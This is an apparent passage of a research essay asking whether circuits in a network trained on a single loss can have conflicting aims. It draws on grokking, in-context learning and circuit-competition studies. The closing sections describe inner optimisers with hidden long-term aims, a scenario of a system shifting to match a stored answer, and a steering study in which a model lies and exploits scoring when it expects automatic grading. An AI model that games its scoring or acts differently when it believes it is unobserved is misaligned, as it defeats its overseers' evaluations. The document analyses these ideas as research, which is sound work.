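Weights in both circuits follow the same gradient, so neither circuit has a separate objective. The memorising circuit shrinks because a smaller one lowers the common loss. This shared loss makes the two circuits' functions compatible on the training data, but they can still give opposite answers to a new question. The loss doesn't indicate which answer is right because it never included that question.

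Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking also happens without weight decay, and suspected that gradient descent favors efficient circuits in some other way. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) still treats weight decay as the main cause of the delayed improvement in modular addition. But *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews work in which grokking occurs with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and concludes that no unified explanation exists yet.

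A delay can also occur without two circuits competing. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces the late, sudden improvement in a linear network that can't memorise its training data. The network gets stuck at a solution that is too simple until random noise in training frees it.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) studies the delay on a different algebraic task. It splits each network's output into a part that follows the algebra of the task and a remainder that has memorised the training examples. At step 10,000, 96% of the algebraic part was in a block that could get at most one answer in 60 right. The block that solved the task grew later, and the memorising part disappeared only as accuracy on new questions rose sharply. The successful circuit thus had to replace both the memorising circuit and an earlier algebraic one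 that could not generalise.

### Features that grow like populations

Networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as points on circles, with a different frequency for each circle. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) compares these frequencies to species in an ecosystem. Frequencies with larger initial signals or gradients were more likely to survive training.

This comparison has some mathematics behind it. Suppose a feature's strength $w$ is the product of two equal weights, one leading into the feature and one leading out. With very small training steps, its strength changes at the rate

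$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -2w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

A feature grows in proportion to its current strength, so a strong feature grows faster than a weak one. Suppose two features start at 0.1 and 0.01, and either could supply an output of 1. Their ratio stays at ten to one as they grow, so they end at about 0.91 and 0.09, and the feature that started ahead supplies most of the output. It limits the other's growth by leaving less error to correct, without ever raising the loss.

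A proposal from 2026 takes the analogy further by treating an individual as a coalition of replicators. Chance limits how small a fitness difference natural selection can act on. In a population of 1,000, for instance, selection can hardly act on a difference much smaller than 0.1%. A part that benefits itself can therefore do slight harm to the whole without selection removing it, and the whole has to police its parts most strictly where they could do the most damage. On this view, some internal conflict persists in every individual and provides the variation on which later selection acts. The plan is to extend this to features in neural networks, but the mathematics for that step has not yet been developed.

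Noise could hide small harms in neural networks too, since each training step uses only a batch of examples. But a harm that training fails to remove is different from one that it rewards. The sperm-killing trait spreads because the X chromosome gains from it, whereas in the growth equation a feature that raises the loss shrinks, however strong it already is. For the coalitional account to hold, a feature would need some way to succeed other than by lowering the common loss.

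Conflict may also arise within a network under other learning rules. *Neural Learning as a Game Induced by Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (2026) studies model neurons whose connections change according to the relative timing of signals from the two neurons they join, rather than a loss for the whole network. Learning under this rule is mathematically equivalent to a game with a cooperative part and a zero-sum part. The zero-sum part can keep individual connections changing indefinitely while the network's overall computation stays stable. When every weight follows the gradient of one loss, the updates have no zero-sum part.

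### Rivals that share a layer

Two circuits can compete in one part of a network and help each other in another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a two-layer transformer trained on handwritten characters. Each of 12,800 kinds of character had a fixed label. A training sequence showed two labelled characters and then a third of the same kind as one of them. The loss depended only on whether the network labelled the third correctly.

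The network could solve this in two ways. It could find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which the researchers call in-context learning. Or it could remember from training which label belonged to the character and find that label in the sequence. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels, so that a network that copied would give the new label and one that remembered would give the old one. Copying dominated at first. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then remembering took over.

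To find out where the change happened, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different points in training. When they replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, the behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer at some point, the balance of strategies stopped changing. The two strategies therefore competed for the first layer but used nearly the same second layer.

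The shared layer also explains how remembering, the strategy that eventually displaced copying, first made copying possible. On data that only copying could solve, a new network barely learned. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had finished learning to remember. A second layer from a network trained only to remember also worked, but only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that training.

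Singh and colleagues reproduce this with a toy model. In a version with single numbers, it is

$$L = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha\, a^2 d^2$$

where $a$ is the first-layer part of copying, $d$ is the first-layer part of remembering, and both strategies use $b$ and $c$. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ together. With $b = c = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, copying alone leaves a loss of 0.1, while remembering alone brings it to zero. In the full model, $d$ has many more numbers to learn, so copying rises first and then fades. Each parameter follows the gradient of $L$ throughout.

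According to the model, copying should persist if it is faster to learn than the other strategy and leaves no more loss in the end. When the researchers made matching easier by using exactly the same image for the third character and its match, copying no longer faded. It also showed no sign of fading in a larger network with 12 layers. Which strategy prevailed depended on the data, and neither had its own loss.

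### Races and limited room

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, distinguish between a circuit losing because a rival formed first and losing because the network has no room for it. They trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences produced by $K$ different random processes. In each process, the next state depends only on the current one. The network can memorise all $K$ processes and identify which one produced a sequence, or it can count how often one state follows another within the sequence, which also works for processes that were not in training.

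Below a first threshold, $K_1$, memorising circuits develop first and the network never learns the counting method. Above it, counting appears first, after a training time that doesn't depend on $K$. If $K$ is below a second threshold, $K_2$, the network later switches to memorising. The time before the switch grows roughly as $1/(K_2-K)^2$, so halving the distance to $K_2$ makes counting last about four times as long. Above $K_2$, the network keeps counting indefinitely, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to limited room for storing the processes.

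Between the thresholds, the network can store all the processes but still spends a long time counting. Circuits can therefore compete even when capacity isn't short. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) likewise treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising, and tests whether their speeds predict the network size at which grokking begins.

Engineers can also create competition on purpose. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), the loss makes groups of neurons compete to be used. The groups come to specialise in different kinds of data, and the network stays as accurate as one without them. Since competition can produce a division of labour in this way, finding competition in a network is poor evidence that its parts have different purposes.

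### Aims that training can't tell apart

The argument from shared gradients covers only what affects the training loss. If two versions of a network give the same answers on every training example, gradient descent won't favour either one based on those answers, even if the versions would behave differently elsewhere. In *Partial Agency*, Demski makes this point about inner optimisers, which are trained networks, or parts of them, that search for ways to reach some goal. He says such a system could treat each training question separately, as training rewards it for doing, while valuing something longer-term.

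A reader's comment on the post describes how a system's aim might drift even if training gets it right at first. Suppose a system aims to give accurate answers. As it learns more about the world, it discovers that a location in the computer's memory stores the answer that counts as correct. The accurate answer has always matched the stored one, so the system's aim may shift from being accurate to matching what is stored. Another commenter thought this unlikely, arguing that training favours simple goals that don't require a detailed model of the computer.

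If the whole network has such an aim, the conflict is with its designers, because a conflict of purpose inside the network needs at least two parts with different aims. Demski even expects an inner optimiser to concentrate the gradients in one coherent structure, because other parts would lack the information to exploit its strategy.

A single loss could also produce something like this conflict. If engineers trained a delivery robot in a building where the shortest corridors were also the brightest, one circuit might come to favour short routes and another bright ones. Both would lower the loss, and they would favour the same routes throughout training. In a building where the shortest corridor was dark, they would favour different routes. The networks in which memorising and generalising circuits both survived show that training can leave such conflicts in place. But a circuit that responds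 to light doesn't necessarily pursue it. To show that it does, researchers would have to find that it changes its methods when the usual one stops leading to bright places.

Evidence from large language models is suggestive at best. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, researchers measured how Qwen3.6-27B's internal activity differed between prompts stating that a program would grade the answer and prompts stating that a person would. Adding this difference to the model's activity affected how often it chose violent actions, told falsehoods or exploited flaws in a task's scoring. The researchers take this as support for the idea that reinforcement learning can leave a model with "split personas", one that behaves well in safety tests and another that exploits the scoring when it expects automatic grading.

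The result would also fit a single policy that behaves differently depending on who appears to be grading. Like most current language models, this one was probably trained on several losses in stages, so even two real personas wouldn't be evidence against the single-loss premise. In networks trained on a single loss, researchers have observed both limited capacity and competition between circuits. None of these experiments shows a conflict of purpose, but most weren't designed to look for one, since they measured which circuit produced the answers and not whether any circuit was pursuing a result of its own.
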